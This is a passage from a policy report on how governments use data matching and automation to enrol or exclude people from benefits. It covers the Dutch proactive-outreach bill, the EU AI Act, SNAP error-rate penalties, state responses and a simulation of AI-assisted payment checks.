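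In a pilot, officials compared UWV and SVB records for a group of 1,000 people to find pensioners who seemed to be missing the supplement. The pilot brought money to 28 households, but when staff contacted people individually, they found that 75% of the potential target group did not qualify. The government concluded that non-take-up may be smaller than it had thought and that officials need more recent data on income and savings.

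Dutch agencies already exchange data on people's savings to check whether anyone is receiving too much in benefits. Ministerie van SZW's *Financiering proactieve dienstverlening en plenaire behandeling wetsvoorstel* (2026), a briefing for ministers at the social affairs department, found no technical or financial obstacle to also using these data to reach people who are receiving too little, only the lack of a legal basis. The bill it discusses would open up some of the tax authority's income data, but using savings data would take a further change in the rules.

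Confidentiality rules caused a similar difficulty. In January 2026 the government changed the bill because the confidentiality clause in the social assistance act might have blocked the outreach the bill was meant to allow. An agency may still choose whether to do outreach, but once it decides to, it must process the available data it needs (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

### Keeping outreach apart from enforcement

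The government also wanted people to trust the outreach, so the bill as introduced bars agencies from using data they receive for outreach to police claimants. It also formally abolishes SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people as fraud risks. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not adequately check how the system worked.

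The bar does not stop agencies from using data in their own files for enforcement where the law already allows it. It also ends once someone makes a claim and the ordinary checks begin, so a woman who applies after getting a letter about social assistance would face the same scrutiny as any other applicant.

Edgar Mulder, an MP for the right-wing PVV, proposed letting agencies use the outreach data for enforcement too. The minister advised parliament against this in *Appreciatie amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder ter vervanging van nr. 37* (Ministerie van SZW, 2026), arguing that outreach and enforcement are different purposes. How strictly the final law bars the use of outreach data for enforcement depends on what happened to the amendment.

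Another MP, Schenk (2026), wanted municipalities to receive only a result from the tax authority, without the personal data behind it (*Motie van het lid Schenk*). One of the American interviewees likewise suggested that an agency could send only a flag marking someone as eligible. This limits what can leak or be misused. But a flag can be wrong, as many of the matches in Telangana were, and the office that receives it can't see why. People would therefore need a way to get the original record corrected.

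The bill allows agencies to contact people who may be missing out on money, but doesn't require them to. The government feared that under a duty, people might bring claims because an agency had contacted them late or not at all. Leaving contact optional avoids those disputes, but it also leaves people without an enforceable right. In South Korea's debate over consent and applications, Lee thinks only a dated claim can give people that right.

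### Why the Dutch bill stops short of automatic awards

The Dutch government expects automatic awards would sharply reduce non-take-up, and it already makes some, such as an income-related payment for families with children. It left automatic awards out of the bill because most benefits depend on household details that no agency holds. Parliament would first have to simplify the conditions and decide what to do about people who had received money by mistake. Biekman (2026), in *Motie van het lid Biekman*, pointed out that the coalition agreement names automatic awards as a long-term aim, but the bill doesn't set out how to reach it.

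The lower house passed the bill on 29 September 2026, according to Enneking's *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening* (2026). A bill then needs the Senate's approval to become law. Exchanging data with bodies such as the tax authority also requires a separate decree. When the government sent parliament a draft of the decree in August, the Ministerie van SZW warned that the cabinet had not yet discussed it and that parts could change (*Reactie op verzoek commissie over toezenden conceptbesluit proactieve dienstverlening SZW*, 2026).

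Funding is also uncertain. In the spring the government dropped the budget it had reserved for outreach on general social assistance, the benefit with the 35% take-up gap. Parliament objected, and four days before the vote Ministerie van SZW's *Dekking proactieve dienstverlening (algemene bijstand)* (2026) announced one-off funding for 2027.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for agencies that use AI in benefit decisions. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that enrols people therefore faces the same requirements as one that cuts them off, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system, and tell people when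 it helps to make decisions about them.

These duties will not apply to this group of systems until 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Much automatic enrolment may fall outside the EU AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Portugal's match, which compares a household's income with a ceiling, would probably not count as AI, but a model that predicts who is likely to qualify probably would.

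Whether the EU AI Act covers a system is a poor guide to whether the system causes harm. Spain's BOSCO program may fall outside the Act because it checked applicants against set rules, yet it refused people who qualified. The GDPR covers both rule-based and AI systems whenever they process personal data.

### Fear of immigration enforcement in the United States

Several American interviewees worried that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could get data that agencies had shared to enrol people. In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that federal health officials had given the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, personal data on Medicaid enrollees, including their immigration status. A group of states sued over the transfer.

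Research on earlier periods suggests that fear of immigration enforcement reduces enrolment, even among people entitled to benefits. Watson (2014), in *Inside the Refrigerator*, found that tougher federal enforcement lowered Medicaid participation among the children of non-citizens, even when the children were citizens. Alsan and Yang, in *Fear and the Safety Net*, studied Secure Communities, a programme that checked the immigration status of people arrested by local police. As it spread between 2008 and 2014, fewer Hispanic citizens enrolled in SNAP and in insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The effect was larger in households that included non-citizens.

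Both studies measure the effect of enforcement in general, so they can't show how much sharing benefit records would add. But they suggest the damage could spread well beyond the people ICE is looking for.

Automatic enrolment could ease this fear or make it worse. A family that is afraid to apply might still get help for a citizen child if the state enrols the child from records it already holds. But if parents believe that every agency shares its data, they may avoid the school-meal form or clinic visit that would create the record. Sending only a flag would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a list of recipients' names and addresses could be useful to ICE.

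### What claimants say

Pensioners in Britain seem fairly comfortable with automatic awards. DWP's *Older people's attitudes to automatic awards of Pension Credit* (2009) asked older people about the principle of automating parts of the process. They thought it would help people find out what they were due, reduce the stigma of claiming, and be convenient. They had concerns, including privacy, but generally thought the advantages outweighed them.

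Attitudes to a hypothetical scheme can differ from reactions to a real one, but hardly anyone opted out of the 2010–11 payment study. Both studies are more than 15 years old, and people may have become warier about data since then.

The more recent Pension Credit interviews that DWP commissioned mainly covered the experience of claiming. Between July and September 2025, researchers spoke by phone to 70 pensioners and helpers, some of whom they found by matching benefit and tax records to identify people who seemed to be missing out. Some of these people had never heard of Pension Credit, and those missing out said they would be interested in applying if they had clearer information. Recipients generally found claiming simpler and quicker than they had expected. This suggests that some people don't claim because they expect it to be hard, though people who gave up partway might describe the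 process differently.

Many of the people the researchers approached were also suspicious of being contacted, and some of them or their relatives feared a scam. Call-screening systems blocked some of the reminder calls. The researchers concluded that a DWP phone number people could check would have helped. An agency that writes to people or pays them unexpectedly faces the same suspicion, and matching more records won't reduce it.

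While drafting their bill, Dutch officials asked members of the public about proactive outreach. Some worried that people who refused it might not foresee the consequences. Under the bill, an agency has to stop using someone's data for outreach if they object, but it can keep the objection on file for no more than five years. By then the person may have lost a job or a partner and may welcome a letter about benefits.

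## What separates automation that enrols from automation that excludes

Portugal and Spain both give poorer households a discount on electricity, and both check official records to decide who gets it. Portugal's matching put nearly 700,000 households on its first automatic list, while Spain's software refused some people who qualified. Both governments had the data and the legal power to use it, but Spain left more to the household. Customers identified by Portugal's matching had to do nothing, whereas everyone in Spain had to apply, and anyone the software wrongly refused had to complain. The other schemes also differ in how much people have to do, especially when the records are inadequate.

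### When the records fall short

| Scheme | If a record or reply was missing or in doubt | Who had to act next | Ways to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts health insurance, to 2009 | The state chose a free plan after 14 days | The state | The state had already checked incomes |
| Sheffield school meals | The council applied anyway | The council | Parents could object first |
| Portugal's electricity discount | No match meant no discount | The customer | A form to the supplier, and a new match every year |
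| US Child Tax Credit, 2021 | No tax return usually meant no payment | The parents | Claim the missing money on the next return |
| Medicaid renewal, 2023 | The state sent a form and ended cover if nobody replied | The enrollee | After a federal order, states restored cover to nearly 500,000 people |
| Indiana's benefits, 2007–09 | Staff often refused the claim | The claimant | A different worker on every call |
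| Missouri's SNAP interviews | The state could refuse after 30 days | The claimant | A phone line with 50-minute average waits, then a court order |
| Telangana's ration cards | The state cancelled the card, often without a visit | The family | A review for those who asked, after a court order |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Officials stopped payments and could reclaim a year's money | The parent | Little until the courts changed their reading of the law in 2019 |
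| Spain's electricity discount | The software refused some applicants with missing income data | The applicant | A complaint, without access to the program's code |

In Massachusetts and Sheffield, people who never replied got the benefit. In the other eight schemes, people with a gap in their records went without unless they acted. Portugal's scheme, one of the eight, still raised enrolment greatly, so requiring people to act doesn't make a scheme harmful by itself. It also matters how many people have such gaps and whether they lose something they already depend on. A Portuguese tenant whom the matching misses pays the same bill as before, whereas the families in Telangana had been buying subsidised food until the state cancelled their cards.

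A mistake in someone's favour can also turn into a debt. States must recover SNAP overpayments by law, according to *SNAP Quality Control*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Households usually have to repay even when the agency made the mistake, and agencies caused more than half of the overpaid dollars in fiscal year 2023, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that opposes the recent SNAP cuts. An agency that pays people based on old income data and then reclaims the money can leave them worse off than if it had never found them. South Korea's plan avoids part of this problem, because officials who apply on behalf of a household in urgent need without its consent won't have to recover overpayments.

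People whose cases can't be settled from records also need to be able to reach someone who can settle them. Indiana and Missouri failed to provide this access, and the Los Angeles experiment with SNAP interviews raised approvals by improving it.

Some faults are quick to repair once someone finds them. The Medicaid systems had probably been assessing whole households for years, but federal officials could order a repair when they found out. Nobody had comparable power over Spain's software, and Civio spent more than six years winning the right to see its code.

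Researchers studied some of these schemes because they worked, and courts and journalists exposed others because they failed. Ten cases picked that way can suggest which features to look for, but not how much each one matters.

### A renewal with 100,000 households

The effect of silence is easier to isolate in an invented example. Suppose 100,000 households are due for renewal and 85,000 of them still qualify. The agency's records confirm 50,000 of the 85,000, and 60% of people who get a form send it back. Suppose also that neither the records nor the forms ever pass a household that doesn't qualify. Then

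eligible households lost = eligible households that must reply × share who don't reply

If everyone must reply, the agency loses 85,000 × 40%, or 34,000 eligible households. If it renews the matches automatically and sends forms to the rest, only 35,000 eligible households have to reply, and it loses 14,000. If it keeps everyone who doesn't reply, it loses none, but up to 15,000 ineligible households stay enrolled.

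The last column of the table changes one number, so that the records confirm 70,000 households instead of 50,000.

| Rule | Eligible households lost | Ineligible households kept | Eligible households lost if records confirm 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must reply | 34,000 | 0 | 34,000 |
| Matches renew, the rest get forms | 14,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Silence keeps people enrolled | 0 | Up to 15,000 | 0 |

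Better records don't keep more households enrolled if the agency requires everyone to reply. Under the second rule, which doesn't require this, they keep 8,000 more households enrolled. To match that with the original records, the agency would have to raise the share of forms returned from 60% to about 83%. By comparison, recorded calls in Wisconsin raised Medicaid renewals by one percentage point.

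In the example, each extra 100 automatic renewals of eligible households save 40 from losing the benefit, because the other 60 would have sent the form back. In the states that the US Digital Service helped, the number saved was about 36.

If the agency keeps silent households, the number of wrongful awards depends on how many ineligible households return the form. If 60% of them also return it, the agency finds 9,000 and keeps 6,000. It would then keep 14,000 more eligible households than under the second rule, but make 6,000 wrongful awards. Many people would accept that trade for health insurance. It looks worse for a cash benefit that the agency later reclaims, because the 6,000 households would build up debts.

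An agency judged only on the ineligible households it pays would rate the first two rules equally, although the first loses 20,000 more eligible households. If its records sometimes showed ineligible households as eligible, it would prefer to make everyone reply. SNAP's main measure of accuracy also largely leaves out eligible households that lose benefits.

### Which errors cost a state money

In England, schools get extra money for each child a council registers, an incentive that favours enrolment. SNAP's incentives now discourage enrolment.

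Each month, states check a sample of households on SNAP, and USDA rechecks about half of the cases. From these it calculates the payment error rate:

payment error rate = (money paid to ineligible households + overpayments to eligible ones + underpayments to eligible ones) ÷ total benefits paid

The error rate adds the three kinds of error together, so underpayments don't offset overpayments. FRAC (2026), a group that campaigns against hunger, gives the example of a state that pays out $10 million in a month. If $200,000 goes to ineligible households and the state overpays others by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000, its error rate is 6%, not 4%. For fiscal year 2026, USDA told states to leave out errors of $58 or less unless the household was ineligible. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, equal to $10.1 billion.

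This formula leaves out wrongful denials. If a household is due $200 and the state pays it $100, that is a $100 payment error, but if the state wrongly refuses the household, there is no payment error.

A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers households that a state refused, suspended or cut off. It was 43.81% nationally in fiscal year 2024. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* figures for that year put it at 18% in Idaho and 82% in Georgia. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the rate also counts late or unclear notices, so a correct refusal with a confusing letter counts as an error. A second article by FRAC (2026) therefore overstates wrongful refusals by treating a rate above 50% as meaning that the state wrongly turned away more than half of eligible people.

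The procedural rate misses other people. FRAC points out that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the interview, the state records the denial as proper. This group could be large. CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants fail because they don't complete the process, though some of them would have been ineligible. The payment error rate counts no wrongful exclusions and the procedural rate counts only some, so a state could improve both while losing more eligible people.

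Only the payment error rate will decide how much states pay towards SNAP benefits, which the federal government has always funded in full. Under the 2025 budget law, a state with a rate below 6% will pay nothing. It will pay 5% of its benefit costs if its rate is at least 6%, 10% if it is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10% (Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026)). The charge starts in October 2027 under current law. A state with a high rate of faulty refusals has to write a plan to correct them, but faces no comparable charge. Congress used to pay states bonuses for good access to SNAP, but ended them in 2018.

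Suppose a state pays out $1 billion a year and has an error rate of 6.5%, or $65 million. It would owe $50 million. It then demands more proof from households whose incomes are hard to check, such as the self-employed, and households that together receive $50 million a year drop out. If the error rate in those cases was 18%, total errors fall by $9 million. The state's error rate falls to 5.9% ($56 million ÷ $950 million) and it owes nothing, although its staff are no more accurate and every household that left may have been entitled to some benefit.

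The law also delays the charge for states with rates of 13.33% or more. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that New Jersey, which cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year, could owe about $100 million in fiscal year 2028. Georgia, at 15.21%, would owe nothing that year.

On 6 December 2026, leaders of the agriculture committees from both parties released a draft farm bill that would delay the start of the whole scheme from fiscal year 2028 to 2030 (Times Republican, *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*, 2026). The conservative House Freedom Caucus opposes the delay. Republicans had earlier offered a one-year delay, then agreed to two years after the midterm elections (Higham, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, 2026).

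### How states have responded

The Urban Institute, a research organisation, surveyed state SNAP agencies in May and June 2026, and 39 replied. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*, published by the agencies' own association, gives the results:

| Response to the pressure on error rates | States |
|---|---|
| Using or considering AI or automation to reduce errors | 32 of 39 |
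| Already introducing tools that flag high-risk cases | 16 of 39 |
| Adding staff or considering it | 22 of 39 |
| Relying less on what applicants say about themselves, or considering it | 29 of 38 |
| Giving less attention to paying people on time | 15 of 38 |
| Pausing other improvements to their systems | 14 of 38 |

Most of the states are doing several of these things at once. More staff should help claimants and improve accuracy. Asking for more proof could stop some wrong payments, but it also gives eligible people another document they might fail to provide. A pause in systems work may delay tools that would spare people from filling in forms. U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates* describes an event where an APHSA official acknowledged that simpler rules reduce churn and save staff time but can make payments less accurate.

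Arizona went furthest. Bergh and Rosenbaum write that it laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and then asked for much more paperwork. The state apparently refused applicants who couldn't document who lived with them, even when it had no reason to doubt what they said. Some applicants reported needing a signed statement from someone who could confirm that nobody else lived in their home. SNAP enrolment there fell by more than half in ten months. The state has since dropped that rule. Blake (2026) reports in *SNAP tracker map shows states where most people lost food assistance* that enrolment in October 2026 was 43% below its July 2025 level, so some people may have come back.

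Illinois and Georgia now make most households prove their eligibility twice as often. In the renewal example, an eligible household that doesn't reply could then lose its benefits at either of two renewals a year.

None of these changes needed sophisticated software. Arizona halved its caseload mainly with paperwork and too few staff to process it.

### A simulation of AI checks before payment

In principle, AI could lower the error rate without turning anyone away. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for a check that some states already make, in which an experienced worker reviews a case before the first payment. No state has enough staff to check every case fully, so reviewers have to choose where to look.

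One method uses a statistical model to rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error, which the reviewer then has to find. The other uses a language model to read the case file and flag a specific problem, such as a payslip that doesn't match the wage the caseworker entered. The simulation applied both methods, separately and together, to federal audit records of real SNAP cases from fiscal year 2024.

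| | Risk scores alone | AI flags alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed time per check | 10 minutes for each part of a case | 5 minutes for each flag | As in the other columns |
| Assumed chance that the reviewer corrects an error that is there | 50% | 80% | As in the other columns |
| Places brought below a 6% error rate, out of 27 | 25 | 19 | 26 |

The 27 places are the states, plus Washington, DC, that started at 6% or above. Where risk scores alone and the combination both reached the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination. In almost every case, the reviews cost far less than the charge they would avoid.

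Chohlas-Wood assumed, without running an AI on any case files, that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. These assumptions account for much of the advantage. At 5 minutes each, a reviewer checks 12 flags an hour, of which about 10 are real, and corrects nearly 8. A reviewer without flags checks six case parts an hour and would correct only three even if all six contained errors. The combination stayed cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood changed the main assumptions one at a time, but several of them could be too optimistic at once.

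AI also can't flag a job that the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, the simulated flags ran out while the state's error rate was still above 6%. Depending on which errors the AI could detect, flags alone brought between 14 and 27 places below the target. The target would be harder to reach in reality, because the public audit records leave out ineligible households and so understate most states' error rates.

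The simulation doesn't measure wrongful denials, delays or extra requests for documents, as Chohlas-Wood says. These could be substantial. Suppose the AI raises 100,000 flags and 20,000 are false. If reviewers respond to half of the false flags by asking the household for another document, and 40% don't reply, 4,000 households lose their benefit because of a software mistake. The payment error rate wouldn't include them. Reviewers might dismiss most false flags at a glance, but caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment often accepted wrong suggestions.

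Chohlas-Wood recommends that pilots also track processing times, paperwork and access to the correct benefit amount. A state could also run the same check on cases it is about to refuse. The imagined system already tests whether the eligibility decision follows from the documents, so it could catch a caseworker who had wrongly counted a household as over the limit. The 2025 law gives states no financial reason to do this.

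### Law, staffing and politics

SNAP lost about 5.7 million people, nearly 14% of its recipients, between July 2025 and August 2026, according to Blake. The cost charge is one of several possible causes. The 2025 law also extended work requirements and removed many legal immigrants from eligibility, and the Associated Press, in Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026), cites new work rules, stricter checks and backlogs. A better job market is an unlikely cause because unemployment stayed around 4%, as CBPP points out in Castro's *Millions of children lose SNAP benefits as Medicaid changes loom* (2026). The Trump administration disputes critics' explanation of the fall.

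CBPP's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) tries to separate the charge's effect from other causes of the fall in enrolment. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast 2.8 million fewer recipients in an average month of fiscal year 2026, but the actual fall was on course to reach 4.5 million. The office assumed that the charge would have no effect before 2028, so CBPP attributes most of the gap to states reacting early. But the office may also have underestimated the effect of the work rules, or the disruption when a government shutdown delayed benefits in late 2025. Enrolment fell in every state except Wisconsin, and the charge can't explain much of the fall in Idaho and South Dakota, whose error rates are well below 6%.

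Rules can remove people from a benefit programme without any change in technology. In *Screening Out the Needy*, Cai, Kim and Leung (2026) studied the return of SNAP work requirements in the 2010s for adults without children. They compared people aged 45 to 49, who were subject to the rule, with exempt people aged 50 to 55, in counties that brought the rule back and counties in the same states that had not. The rule cut SNAP participation by 4.4 percentage points, or 7%, and did not raise employment. The people who left disproportionately had lower incomes.

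Cai and colleagues argue that some of the people who drop out lose nearly the full value of the benefit, because they can't meet the requirement or can't document that they do. When they count those losses, the cost to participants for each dollar the government saves rises from $1.27 to $2.19.

Matching systems cannot enrol people whom the law excludes, and more restrictions may follow. PBS News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance* (2026) reports that a proposed rule could end eligibility for about 6.3 million people by fiscal year 2029.

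A more generous law can also make automation look more effective than it is. Child poverty in the United States fell to a record low of 5.2% in 2021, when the IRS paid the Child Tax Credit automatically, according to the post on Moynihan's newsletter. But Congress had made the credit more generous at the same time.

Cases where only one thing changed are the best way to tell these explanations apart. Indiana's counties had the same benefit rules and governor, but enrolment fell where the state automated. The US Digital Service repaired Medicaid software without changing who qualified, and renewals rose. The process therefore affects enrolment even when law and politics stay the same.

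Massachusetts is the opposite case, because the system stayed the same but whether officials used it depended on the budget. While the default was on, its effect was up to twice as large as that of the state's penalty for going without insurance, according to the same post.

The effect of staffing is harder to isolate. Indiana recovered with more local staff, but it also abandoned the task queues. Arizona cut staff and added paperwork at about the same time. Missouri's estimates of what extra workers would achieve come from a model that nobody has tested. A state that added interviewers in some randomly chosen offices, and changed nothing else, would provide better evidence than any of these three cases.

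The farm bill could provide another test. If Congress delays the charge, the work requirements will remain but the most urgent financial pressure on states will ease. If refusals over missing paperwork then fall, with no matching change in refusals under the work rules, that would suggest the charge had been keeping eligible people out.
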